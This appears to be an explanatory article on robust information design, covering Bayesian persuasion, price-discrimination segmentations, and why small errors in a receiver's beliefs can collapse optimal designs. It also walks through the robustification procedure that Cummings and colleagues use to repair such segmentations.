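# Robust information design when the receiver's beliefs are slightly wrong

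## What does an information designer do, and what does the standard theory assume about the receiver?

Information design is the part of economic theory that studies how one party, the designer, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, purely by choosing what the receiver learns. The designer doesn't pay the receiver, restrict the receiver's choices or change the rules of the game. For example, a school decides how coarse its grades will be, and an online marketplace decides how much of its customer data to show a merchant. The receiver looks at the information and then acts in its own interest. Economists and computer scientists can now compute the best design for a wide range of such problems, usually by assuming that the receiver's beliefs are exactly right. Robust information design is the study of designs that still work when those beliefs are slightly wrong.

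The standard model of information design comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A designer and a receiver both care about some state of the world, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and they start from the same prior, which is a probability for each possible state. Before the state is known, the designer announces a signaling scheme, which is a rule that assigns a signal to each state, possibly at random. After seeing the signal, the receiver uses Bayes's rule to turn the prior into a posterior, the probability of each state given that signal, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the model's central technique to Aumann and Maschler's earlier work on repeated games with incomplete information.

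Bayes's rule requires the posteriors, weighted by how often each one occurs, to average to the prior. A scheme that makes the receiver more confident of guilt after some signals must therefore make the receiver less confident after others. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction, so any collection of posteriors with the right average comes from some scheme. To produce the posterior μ_s with frequency τ_s, the designer sends signal s in state ω with probability μ_s(ω) · τ_s / μ(ω), where μ(ω) is the prior probability of ω.

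### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the designer is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The judge convicts or acquits, and gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (which witnesses to call, which tests to run) and must report the outcome honestly.

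With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for an innocent defendant with probability 3/7. The probability of a "guilty" report is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge's posterior probability of guilt after that report is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At 0.5 the judge is indifferent between conviction and acquittal, and convicts. An "innocent" report has probability 0.4 and leads to a posterior of 0. The posteriors average to the prior, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The judge now convicts 60 percent of defendants, twice as many as when the investigation always uncovers the truth, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

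No scheme can get more than 60 percent of defendants convicted. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of those convicted must be guilty, and only 30 percent of defendants are. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she gives the right verdict 70 percent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

In general, the most the designer can get can be found from a graph of the designer's expected payoff against the receiver's posterior. In this example, the payoff curve is 0 below 0.5 and jumps to 1 at 0.5. The lowest concave curve that never falls below it is a straight line of slope 2 up to 0.5 and flat from there on. The height of this concave curve at the prior is the designer's maximum expected payoff, which is 0.6 when the prior is 0.3. The designer gains from persuasion exactly when the concave curve is above the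 payoff curve at the prior.

Signals can also take the form of advice. Whatever a scheme achieves, another scheme achieves by recommending an action, provided that the receiver always wants to follow the recommendation. Economists call this proviso obedience. Write π(a | ω) for the probability that the scheme recommends action a in state ω, and u(a, ω) for the receiver's payoff. Obedience requires, for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

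Σ_ω μ(ω) · π(a | ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

When b is the next best action, dividing the left side by the probability of the recommendation gives the receiver's margin, which is how much the receiver expects to gain from the intended action over the next best one. The judge's margin after "innocent" is 1. After "guilty" it is zero, since 0.3 − 0.7 × 3/7 = 0. The obedience conditions and the designer's expected payoff are both linear in the probabilities π, so Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the search for the best scheme as a linear program. A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and fast general algorithms exist for solving it.

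The margin is zero because the prosecutor would otherwise have room to improve the scheme. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after "guilty", the prosecutor could report a few more innocent defendants as guilty, and the judge would still convict after every "guilty" report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version for a receiver with finitely many actions. Except under some knife-edge preferences, an optimal scheme that helps the designer leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions at every posterior that keeps all the states possible.

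### What the receiver must know and do

The 60 percent conviction rate requires the judge to hold the correct prior, know how often the investigation reports innocent people as guilty, apply Bayes's rule correctly, and convict when indifferent. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) lists the standard assumptions: the possible states, actions and messages, the prior, and both parties' payoffs are common knowledge; the announced scheme is fully binding; and the state is the only thing the receiver doesn't know.

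The theory relies heavily on the binding announcement, or commitment. A prosecutor who could pick the report after seeing the evidence would choose "guilty" every time, and a judge who understood this would ignore the report and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by citing settings where law or procedure enforces something close to it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the main medical journals consider only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. The designer may even withhold results, so long as every message is verifiable and the receiver knows which investigation took place. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) adds that the full-commitment outcome can sometimes survive even when the designer might be unable to run any experiment.

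Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver chooses the action the designer prefers, partly to simplify notation, but the assumption also ensures that the prosecutor has a best scheme. If an indifferent judge acquitted, a false-report rate of exactly 3/7 would produce no convictions, while any rate just below it would produce convictions but could be improved by raising it slightly. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) notes that most of the literature makes the same assumption, and that a receiver who breaks ties the other way can leave the designer with the lowest payoff that any information policy would yield.

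### Dividing a market

The receiver can also be a seller. Third-degree price discrimination means charging different prices to different groups of buyers, such as students and pensioners, and it requires information about who belongs to which group. Cummings, Devanur and colleagues (2020) study it in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* with advertising exchanges in mind. The exchange knows things about the person viewing a web page and can pass some of them to the site's publisher before the publisher sets a minimum price for the advertising slot. The designer's signaling scheme is then a segmentation, which assigns each buyer to a segment, possibly at random. The seller sees only the segment and posts one price there, and the buyer purchases if the good is worth at least that much to her.

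The quantile of a price is the probability that a buyer's value is at least that price, which is the probability of a sale. Expected revenue is the price times its quantile, and the monopoly price maximises it. Consumer surplus is what buyers' purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. Social welfare is the total value that the sales create. It equals revenue plus consumer surplus when production costs nothing, as in this literature's basic model.

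Suppose buyers are equally likely to value a good at 1, 2 or 3. A price of 1 sells to everyone and earns 1, a price of 2 sells to two-thirds of buyers and earns 4/3, and a price of 3 sells to one-third and earns 1, so the seller charges 2. Only buyers with value 3 gain any surplus, so consumer surplus is 1/3 and welfare is 5/3. Selling to everyone would create welfare of 2, so 1/3 is lost because buyers with value 1 don't buy.

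Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, determined what segmentation can achieve here when the designer knows every buyer's value. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, the seller cannot earn less than without segmentation (a seller can always ignore the segments), and the two together cannot exceed the welfare from selling to everyone. They proved that every combination of consumer surplus and profit within these limits is attainable. Surprisingly, this means segmentation can make trade fully efficient while the seller earns no more than before and buyers collect the entire gain.

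The proof uses equal-revenue distributions, in which every price in the support (the set of values that occur) earns the seller the same revenue. For each such price, the share of buyers whose value is at least that price equals the lowest value in the support divided by the price. With values 1, 2 and 3, these shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so half the buyers have value 1, a sixth have value 2 and a third have value 3. In the working-paper version, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) show that any market with monopoly price p is a mixture of equal-revenue distributions that all include p in their support. If the designer splits the market into these distributions, charging p in every segment is still optimal for the seller, so revenue is the same as without segmentation. The lowest value in each segment is also an optimal price, and at that price everybody in the segment buys.

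For the market with values 1, 2 and 3, such a split looks like this:

| Segment | Weight | Shares of values 1, 2, 3 | Price | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/6 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole market | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | 4/3 | 2/3 |

To produce it, the designer puts every buyer with value 1 into A. Buyers with value 2 go to A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and those with value 3 go to A with probability 2/3 and to B otherwise. Revenue stays at 4/3, so the seller, like the judge, is better informed but no better off. Consumer surplus doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and welfare reaches 2. Buyers with value 1 now get the good but pay their full value for it, while average surplus rises by 1/3 for buyers with value 2 and by 2/3 for buyers with value 3.

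All this depends on how the seller chooses among prices that earn the same revenue. In segment A, prices 1, 2 and 3 all earn 1, and the table is calculated for a seller who picks the lowest. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) describes optimal segmentation as essentially a matter of tie-breaking, because a seller who picked the highest of these prices in each of the same segments would leave buyers with no surplus and reduce welfare to its minimum.

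In the 2015 article, Bergemann and colleagues stated that wherever a seller prices at random within a segment, a segmentation with one fixed price per segment can reproduce the outcome. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, shows that this supporting claim fails under the article's own definition, because the replacement segments can have identical compositions and then count as one segment. Labelling each segment with its price as well as its composition fixes the problem, and the main theorem still holds.

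### When the designer sees only a type

Few designers know what a good is worth to each buyer. Cummings and colleagues assume instead that the designer observes the buyer's type, such as "student", and that each of T types has its own distribution of values. The theory in which the designer knows each buyer's exact value is the special case where every type has a single value.

Their example adds noise to the market above. There are three equally common types, and a buyer of type t has value t with probability z and each of the other two values with probability (1 − z)/2. The type reveals the value at z = 1 and reveals nothing at z = 1/3. At z = 0.49, the type is still useless for segmentation because price 2 earns the seller the most from each type separately. A price's revenue in a mixed segment is the average of its revenues across the types in it, so price 2 remains best however the designer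 mixes them. The threshold is z = 1/2, where price 1 earns as much as price 2 from type 1, and price 3 earns as much as price 2 from type 3.

At z = 0.8, revealing the type yields revenue of about 1.73 and consumer surplus of about 0.13, with another 0.13 of value lost. This is more efficient than no segmentation but worse for buyers. The designer cannot achieve full efficiency. Every type now includes some buyers with value 1, so the seller would have to charge 1 in every segment to sell to everyone. But a price that is optimal in every segment is also optimal for the whole market, and the seller prefers a price of 2 for the whole market.

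In the exact-value theory, the designer can reach efficiency without any segment's price rising above the old monopoly price. Noise can also make this impossible. Suppose two-thirds of buyers belong to a type whose value is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the rest belong to a type whose value is always 3. The market as a whole is unchanged. Revealing the type gives welfare of 2, with prices of 1 and 3. If the designer uses only segments in which 2, the old monopoly price, is optimal, welfare cannot exceed 11/6.

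With no neat triangle to rely on, the designer has to compute. Two segments with the same price can merge without changing anything, so one segment per price is enough, and a segment amounts to a recommended price. Let z_p(t) be the mass of type-t buyers whom the designer sends to the segment for price p, and let Rev(t, p) and CS(t, p) be the revenue and consumer surplus that p generates on type t. A designer who puts weight λ on revenue and 1 − λ on consumer surplus solves:

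maximise Σ_p Σ_t z_p(t) · [λ · Rev(t, p) + (1 − λ) · CS(t, p)]

subject to Σ_t z_p(t) · [Rev(t, p) − Rev(t, p′)] ≥ 0 for all prices p and p′,

with the masses non-negative and adding up, for each type, to that type's share of the market. The inequality is the obedience condition again, now for a seller. Everything is linear, and Cummings and colleagues show that the optimal segmentation takes only polynomial time to find.

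### Beliefs that are approximately right

The linear program assumes that the seller knows every type's distribution of values exactly. Cummings and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the seller hold a distribution for each type that may be mistaken, as long as the seller's estimated probability of a sale is within ε_S of the true probability at every price. If a price really sells to a given type half the time and ε_S is 0.01, the seller may believe any figure from 0.49 to 0.51. The largest such gap across all prices is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions, so this distance must be at most ε_S for each type. The seller still knows the segmentation and still maximises exactly, posting the price that would be the monopoly price if its beliefs were true.

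The definition is useful because it does not specify where the seller's beliefs come from. It covers a seller who knows the truth, one who estimates it from the same sales records as the designer, and one who has better data. It applies to segments as well as types, since the error in a segment's quantile is an average of the errors for the types in it. When values are scaled to be at most 1, the seller misjudges the revenue of any price by at most ε_S. The price that looks best to the seller can therefore earn at most 2ε_S less than the truly best price, because the seller may overestimate the revenue of the first by up to ε_S and underestimate that of the second by up to ε_S.

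A slightly mistaken seller therefore loses very little revenue. But the bound on lost revenue does not limit how far the seller's price can be from the one the designer intended. When several prices earn the same revenue, as in segments A and B, an arbitrarily small error can determine which one the seller charges.

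## Why can a tiny error in beliefs ruin an optimal design?

An optimal design usually leaves the receiver only just willing to comply, so pushing the design slightly further loses that compliance altogether. In the prosecutor's problem, let r be the rate at which the investigation reports innocent defendants as guilty. The conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7r as long as r is at most 3/7. Above that rate, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor's payoff therefore reaches its maximum of 0.6 at r = 3/7 and falls to zero at any higher r.

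The judge's beliefs determine where that edge is. A judge whose prior probability of guilt is m convicts after "guilty" only if m is at least (1 − m) · r, so the edge is at r = m/(1 − m). If m is slightly lower than the prosecutor assumed, the real edge is at a lower r, and a scheme designed for the assumed edge has an r above it.

### A judge with a prior of 0.29

Suppose 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor uses the optimal rate of 3/7, but the judge's prior is 0.29. After a "guilty" report, her posterior is 0.29/(0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7), or about 0.488. This is below 0.5, so she acquits. She also acquits after an "innocent" report, so the conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would still convict 30 percent of defendants, because a judge who is certain of guilt convicts whatever her prior was.

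A prior of 0.2999 would have done the same damage, because the direction of the error matters. With a prior of 0.31, the judge's posterior after "guilty" is about 0.512, and she convicts as the prosecutor intended. If the judge is equally likely to err slightly in either direction, the expected conviction rate is 60 percent half the time and zero otherwise. The average is 30 percent, no better than revealing the truth every time.

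The mistake does not make the judge's verdicts less accurate on average, because following the reports would have been no more accurate than acquitting everyone. She therefore has no incentive to correct her prior.

Errors about things other than the prior can have the same effect. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give the example of a seller of apples, a third of which are good. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good apple and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller labels every good apple "probably good" and gives each bad apple the same label with probability 0.499, so the buyer buys about two-thirds of the time. If the buyer's prior that an apple is good is 0.32 instead of 1/3, she never buys. She also never buys if a good apple is worth 0.98 to her instead of 1, or if the seller's randomising device mislabels bad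 apples with probability 0.501 and the buyer takes this into account.

### A seller who is slightly too optimistic

The same thing happens in the market where buyers are equally likely to have values of 1, 2 or 3 and the designer splits them into segments A, B and C. Buyers of types 1 and 2 really have values 1 and 2, but suppose the seller thinks each of them has value 3 with a small probability ε. The seller's estimate of each type's probability of buying is then wrong by at most ε at any price.

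In A, the true shares of buyers with values 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, but the seller believes that a price of 2 sells with probability 1/2 + ε/2 and a price of 3 with probability 1/3 + 2ε/3. It therefore expects revenues of 1, 1 + ε and 1 + 2ε at prices 1, 2 and 3. In B, it expects revenues of 2 at a price of 2 and 2 + ε at a price of 3. The seller charges 3 in both segments, however small ε is. In C, where every buyer has value 2, the price stays at 2.

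| Design and beliefs | Consumer surplus | True revenue | Welfare | Share of buyers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments A, B and C, correct beliefs | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Segments A, B and C, slightly wrong beliefs | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1/2 |
| No segmentation, correct or slightly wrong beliefs | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 |

Because of the error, a segmentation that should have doubled consumer surplus eliminates it. Without segmentation, the same seller would believe that a price of 2 earns 4/3 + 2ε/3 and a price of 3 earns 1 + 2ε, so it would keep charging 2 as long as ε is below 1/4. Even quite large errors leave the price unchanged in the undivided market, because a price of 2 truly earns 1/3 more than the alternatives. The designer removes that margin by splitting the market into equal-revenue distributions. True revenue is 4/3 in every row, so the seller loses no revenue from the error.

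No segmentation of this market could do worse, since consumer surplus can't be negative and the seller can always earn 4/3. Bergemann and colleagues explain the ties in their 2013 working paper. The seller needs some incentive to lower the price, and a weaker incentive leaves more of the gain to buyers. When beliefs are exact, the designer can make that incentive arbitrarily weak.

The ties are more than a by-product of how Bergemann and colleagues build their segments, because Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, also arrives at equal-revenue distributions by starting from a different question. Tekdir asks which possible market is worth the most to buyers when no price may earn the seller more than some cap π. Raising the share of buyers who would pay a given price makes the market more valuable, and this can continue until that price also earns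 π. In the best market, every price from π up therefore earns the same.

If values can be anything up to 1, Tekdir shows that consumer surplus is at most π · ln(1/π), which peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37, when π is also 1/e. A price of 1/e then sells to everyone, but the design makes a price of 1 equally profitable, so the seller has no reason to prefer the lower price. Charging 1 sells to only 37 percent of buyers, which cuts consumer surplus to zero and halves welfare.

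### When indifference is harmless

The receiver's indifference is dangerous only if the designer cares which of the tied actions the receiver chooses. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* shows that a sufficient condition for safety is that, at every belief, all the receiver's best actions are equally good for the designer. This condition holds for a designer who wants only to maximise the seller's revenue, because tied prices earn the same revenue by definition. This designer's loss equals the seller's loss of revenue, which is at most 2ε_S. But the choice between the tied prices in segment A matters to a designer who cares about buyers, because consumer surplus there is 5/6 at a price of 1 and zero at a price of 3.

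There is also no sudden drop when the receiver's best action changes smoothly with beliefs. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* mentions receivers who choose from a continuous range of actions and whose payoff is strictly concave in the action, so they have exactly one best action at each belief. For example, if the receiver wants to choose a number as close as possible to an unknown quantity, a belief error that shifts the quantity's expected value by 0.01 shifts the choice by about 0.01. The judge has only two verdicts, so her choice must jump at some belief. Sellers can choose from a continuous range of prices, but the designer's payoff can still drop suddenly if revenue is flat across that range, as it is in Tekdir's best market.

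If the receiver breaks ties against the designer, the designer can even end up worse off than if they had disclosed nothing. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* changes the judge example so that conviction can lead to life imprisonment or the death penalty. The judge considers the two sentences equivalent, but the prosecutor gets 1 from life imprisonment, 0 from acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. With a prior of 0.25, the usual optimal investigation produces a posterior of 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise. The prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.5 if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour and −0.5 if she breaks them the other way. With no investigation, the judge acquits and the payoff is 0.

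### Near-ties and the fully informed designer

A small error can do damage even when the receiver isn't exactly indifferent. Cummings and colleagues describe a segment in which a low price that nearly everyone accepts earns almost the same revenue as a high price that almost nobody accepts. The graph of revenue against the quantile of the price has a long plateau.

Suppose that 90.1 percent of the buyers in a segment value the good at 0.1 and the other 9.9 percent value it at 1. A price of 0.1 sells to everyone and earns 0.1, which is more than the 0.099 earned at a price of 1. But a seller who thinks that 10.1 percent of buyers would pay 1 expects to earn 0.101 from the higher price and chooses it. This error of 0.2 percentage points stops nine-tenths of the segment from buying. Welfare falls from about 0.19 to 0.10 and consumer surplus from 0.09 to zero, while the seller's true revenue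 falls by only 1 percent.

Plateaus can appear even when every type has a clear best price. In this example, the segment could be a mixture of two types, one with a clear best price of 0.1 and the other with a clear best price of 1. The plateau comes from mixing them, and the designer mixes types to make low prices attractive to the seller.

Cummings and colleagues consider a designer who knows the true distribution of values for every type, while the seller relies on estimates from a sample. They use the plateau to show that the designer cannot simply adopt the segmentation that is optimal for the true distributions. That segmentation may include a plateau segment, and the seller's estimates may then favour the high price. The designer of segments A, B and C even knew every buyer's exact value and still ended up with the worst possible outcome.

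The difficulty therefore remains even when the designer knows everything about the market. Cummings and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on how much data a seller needs to set good prices, where the whole difficulty is learning the distributions. Their designer knows the distributions but doesn't know which mistakes the seller is making. A designer who knew the seller's beliefs exactly could put them into the obedience conditions and solve the linear program again. But the seller could hold any of many slightly different beliefs, and no single set of corrected conditions is right for all of them.

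Better data for the seller may not help either if the tie is exact. Suppose half the buyers in a segment have value 1 and half have value 2, so that prices of 1 and 2 both earn an average of 1 per buyer. A seller who estimates revenue from a random sample of buyers charges 2 whenever more than half the sample has value 2. This happens about half the time, however large the sample is, because more data makes the error smaller but no less likely to lead to the wrong price.

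### Can't the designer just break the tie?

One could object that ties are not a serious problem, because an arbitrarily small change removes them. If the prosecutor reported innocent defendants as guilty at a rate slightly below 3/7, the judge would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would lose almost nothing.

When the receiver's beliefs are exact, the designer can almost always get as close as desired to the standard optimum, even if the receiver breaks every tie against the designer. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* proves this for finitely many states and actions and for all but a negligible set of receiver payoffs.

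*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) extends this to a designer who knows each of the receiver's payoffs only to within a small interval. It considers designers who maximise their worst-case payoff and designers who minimise their worst-case regret, the shortfall from what they could have achieved had they known the receiver's payoffs. As the interval shrinks, both kinds of designer approach the standard optimum if and only if tie-breaking doesn't matter, which is again true of almost all problems.

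In these results, however, the designer chooses the scheme with the size of the possible error in mind. Breaking a tie makes the receiver prefer the intended action by some margin, and a tiny margin protects only against even tinier errors. Chen and Lin (2023) show in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, if the receiver's posterior gives every event a probability within ε of the correct one, the receiver's chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best action. A margin above 2ε therefore always preserves the intended action, but a smaller one may not.

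Yang and Zhang's apple seller has already broken the tie by mislabelling bad apples at a rate of 0.499 instead of 0.5. This persuades a buyer whose prior is 0.333, but not one whose prior is 0.332. To persuade a buyer with a prior of 0.32, the seller would have to cut the rate to about 0.47.

*The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* also gives a market example in which the designer avoids an exact tie. In the example, 49 percent of buyers have value 1 and 51 percent have value 2, so without segmentation the seller charges 2 and buyers get no surplus. The designer puts all the value-1 buyers into one segment, together with value-2 buyers who make up 48 percent of the whole market. This segment earns the seller 0.97 at a price of 1 and 0.96 at a price of 2, so the seller charges 1 and buyers gain 0.48. They would have gained 0.49 at an exact tie, so the designer gives up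 0.01 of buyer surplus to make the seller strictly prefer the lower price.

Now suppose the seller wrongly thinks that a fraction ε of the value-1 buyers would pay 2. If the cheap segment contains a mass h of value-2 buyers, the seller expects 0.49 + h from a price of 1 and 2h + 0.98ε from a price of 2. The low price looks better only if

h < 0.49 − 0.98ε.

Consumer surplus equals h, because each value-2 buyer in the segment gains 1. With h at 0.48, the seller keeps the low price only if ε is below about 1 percent. Above that, consumer surplus falls from 0.48 to zero. To tolerate an error of 5 percent, the designer must reduce h to about 0.44, and to tolerate 10 percent, to about 0.39. The surplus given up for this protection grows in proportion to the error, so it is small when the error is small. In the general guarantee that Cummings and colleagues prove for their repaired segmentations,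 the designer loss, ε_I, must also grow with the seller error, ε_S.

If buyers can move between segments, for instance by deleting an account or hiding their location, a margin can attract high-value buyers to the cheap segment. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. When the seller strictly prefers the low price in that segment, a few more high-value buyers can join without changing the price, so they do. But if the seller is exactly indifferent, any additional high-value buyer makes the seller raise the price, which removes the reason to join. In the paper's two-value example, the cheap segment is stable only at exact indifference, so a designer who adds a margin can't also keep outside buyers from wanting to join.

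The size of the change the designer needs also varies from problem to problem. Gradwohl and colleagues show that no single error size is safe in every problem, because for any given limit on the designer's loss, there is a series of problems in which the tolerable error shrinks towards zero.

In some problems, no change to the design can protect against a small error. In one example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and influences what a recruiter learns by suggesting referees. The candidate's payoff is 1 from a long-term contract, 0.1 from a short-term one and 0 from rejection. The recruiter prefers a short-term contract to a long-term one if there is any doubt about the candidate, and is indifferent between them when certain that the candidate is qualified. If the recruiter breaks this tie in the candidate's favor, revealing everything gives the candidate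 an expected payoff of 0.5. But if the recruiter likes the long-term contract even slightly less than the candidate assumed, the recruiter never offers it, and the candidate's expected payoff is below 0.1 whatever the referees reveal. Stronger evidence can't make the recruiter strictly prefer the long-term contract, because the recruiter is already certain.

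## How is a robustified segmentation built?

Cummings and colleagues repair an optimal segmentation through a procedure they call robustification, which makes each segment slightly more favourable to its intended price. The designer replaces a small share of the segment with buyers of one type, chosen so that the intended price earns clearly more from them than much higher prices do. The designer must know each type's value distribution and the original segmentation, but not the seller's beliefs, so a single new segmentation has to work for every seller whose mistakes are small enough.

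### What the new segmentation must satisfy

Cummings and colleagues scale values so that the highest is 1 and assume the T types are equally common. (A type twice as common as the others can count as two identical types.) A segment σ has a weight w_σ, its share of all buyers, and a mix x_σ, the share of each type within it. Below, w and x describe the original segmentation, and w′ and x′ describe the new one. The designer intends the segment's price to be p*, a monopoly price for the original mix.

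The designer chooses two positive numbers, ε_S and ε_I, with ε_I at least as large as ε_S. The new segmentation must keep every original segment, although it may also add some. It counts as robustified if each original segment whose buyers have an average value of at least ε_I meets three conditions:

1. Weight: w′_σ ≥ (1 − ε_I) · w_σ.
2. Mix: Σ_t |x′_σ,t − x_σ,t| ≤ ε_I.
3. Robustness: in the new mix, no price whose revenue is within ε_S of the maximum has a quantile that is lower than the quantile of p* by ε_I or more.

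Suppose ε_I is 0.05 and a segment contains 20 percent of all buyers. The new segment must still contain at least 19 percent of all buyers. The designer may replace at most 2.5 percent of the segment's buyers with buyers of other types, because each replacement counts twice in the sum, once for the type that loses a buyer and once for the type that gains one. If the intended price sells to 90 percent of the new segment, every price that is nearly optimal for the seller must sell to more than 85 percent of it.

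The robustness condition applies to prices, so it covers any seller whose price earns within ε_S of the best revenue, whether or not mistaken beliefs are the cause. A seller who misjudges quantiles by up to ε can lose up to 2ε of revenue, so a designer who wants to protect against belief errors of size ε should set ε_S to 2ε.

The condition rules out only prices that sell to far fewer buyers than intended. If the seller charges less than p*, everyone who would have bought at p* still buys, and others may too, so welfare and consumer surplus cannot fall. The seller's revenue is still within ε_S of the maximum. A price above p* does little harm if it loses fewer than ε_I of the segment's buyers, since each lost sale is worth at most 1.

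For this reason the designer doesn't need the intended price to beat every other price by a clear margin, which would often be too strict a requirement. In a market with many possible values, two neighbouring prices may have almost the same quantile and revenue. The seller is then nearly indifferent between them, but as Cummings and colleagues point out, this doesn't matter if both prices leave buyers with similar surplus.

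Segments with a very low average value are exempt because robustness can be impossible there. A price can't earn more per buyer than the buyers' average value. If that average is below ε_S, then even a price that nobody accepts earns within ε_S of the maximum revenue per buyer. For example, if ε_S is 0.01 and everyone in a segment values the good at 0.005, a seller who charges 1 loses only 0.005 per buyer. The designer loses little by leaving these segments alone, because together they create less than ε_I of welfare even if everybody in them buys.

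### Tilting a segment

For each segment that isn't exempt, the designer looks for a type t such that

Rev(t, p) < Rev(t, p*) − ε_S · T/ε_I

for every price p whose quantile in the segment is at least ε_I below that of p*. In other words, buyers of type t must make the intended price much more profitable than any price the designer needs to rule out. The search is simple trial and error. With V possible prices and one segment for each, checking every type against every price takes at most T · V² comparisons. Such a type exists if the types' value distributions have a suitable shape and ε_I is large enough relative to ε_S.

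The designer then tilts the segment towards type t, with a tilt weight of ε_I/T:

x′ = (1 − ε_I/T) · x + (ε_I/T) · e_t,

where e_t is a mix that contains only type t. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) takes the same step in persuasion, tilting the receiver's posterior after each recommendation towards a belief at which the recommended action is strictly best, and Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, use robustification for a receiver whose belief the designer has had to estimate.

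A price's revenue in a mix is the average of its revenues across the types. For any price p that the designer needs to rule out, this gives

Rev(x′, p) = (1 − ε_I/T) · Rev(x, p) + (ε_I/T) · Rev(t, p)

< (1 − ε_I/T) · Rev(x, p*) + (ε_I/T) · [Rev(t, p*) − ε_S · T/ε_I]

= Rev(x′, p*) − ε_S.

The second line uses two facts. In the original mix, p can't earn more than p*, because p* is a monopoly price there. Among buyers of type t, p earns less than p* by more than ε_S · T/ε_I. The added buyers make up ε_I/T of the new mix, so p earns less than p* by more than ε_S in the new mix as a whole. A seller who earns within ε_S of the maximum therefore never chooses p.

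For example, in the segment with a long revenue plateau, a price of 0.1 earns only 0.001 more than a price of 1, so a seller who overestimates the share of high-value buyers by 0.2 percentage points charges 1. Suppose there are two types, one for each value, and the designer sets ε_S to 0.002 and ε_I to 0.05. The required gap is then 0.002 × 2/0.05 = 0.08. The low-value type meets this requirement, because a price of 0.1 earns 0.1 from it and a price of 1 earns nothing.

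The tilt weight is 0.05/2 = 0.025, which reduces the share of high-value buyers from 9.9 percent to about 9.65 percent. A price of 1 now yields 0.0965, so the advantage of the low price grows from 0.001 to about 0.0035. The same over-optimistic seller expects to earn about 0.0985 from a price of 1 and keeps the price at 0.1. Consumer surplus in the segment is about 0.087 instead of zero. It would have been 0.089 in the original segment if the seller had made no mistakes.

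The tilt also satisfies the mix condition. It changes the mix by at most 2ε_I/T in total, which is no more than ε_I when there are at least two types.

This argument has one small gap, because the designer chooses type t using quantiles in the original mix, whereas the robustness condition refers to quantiles in the new one. The tilt can move a price from just inside the ε_I limit to just outside it. To cover such prices, the designer can search with a slightly smaller limit, (1 − 1/T) · ε_I, which changes only the constants in the result.

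It would be simpler to add a margin to the obedience conditions and solve the linear program again, but the designer would need to know in advance which prices to rule out in each segment. Those are the prices that sell to far fewer buyers than p*, and they depend on the segment's mix of buyers, which the program is supposed to choose. Requiring a margin over every higher price would remove the need for a list, but it would also rule out harmless near-ties between neighbouring prices.

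### Placing every buyer

Tilting changes how many buyers of each type the segments need. Together, the original segments use exactly the available buyers, with each type making up 1/T of the market. If the designer tilts several segments towards the same type, there may be too few buyers of that type to fill them, while buyers of other types are left without a segment.

Cummings and colleagues solve this in two steps. The designer first multiplies the weight of every original segment, including the exempt ones, by 1 − ε_I. The designer then creates one new segment for each type and puts all the leftover buyers of that type into it. The weight of the new segment for type t is

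1/T − Σ_σ w′_σ · x′_σ,t,

which is the total supply of type t minus what the original segments now use.

The construction works only if this weight is never negative. The worst case is that the designer tilts every segment towards the same type t, which raises that type's share by at most ε_I/T in each segment. The original segments then use at most

(1 − ε_I) · Σ_σ w_σ · (x_σ,t + ε_I/T) = (1 − ε_I) · (1 + ε_I)/T = (1 − ε_I²)/T.

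This is less than 1/T, so some buyers are always left over. The first equality holds because the original segments use 1/T of type t in total and their weights add up to 1.

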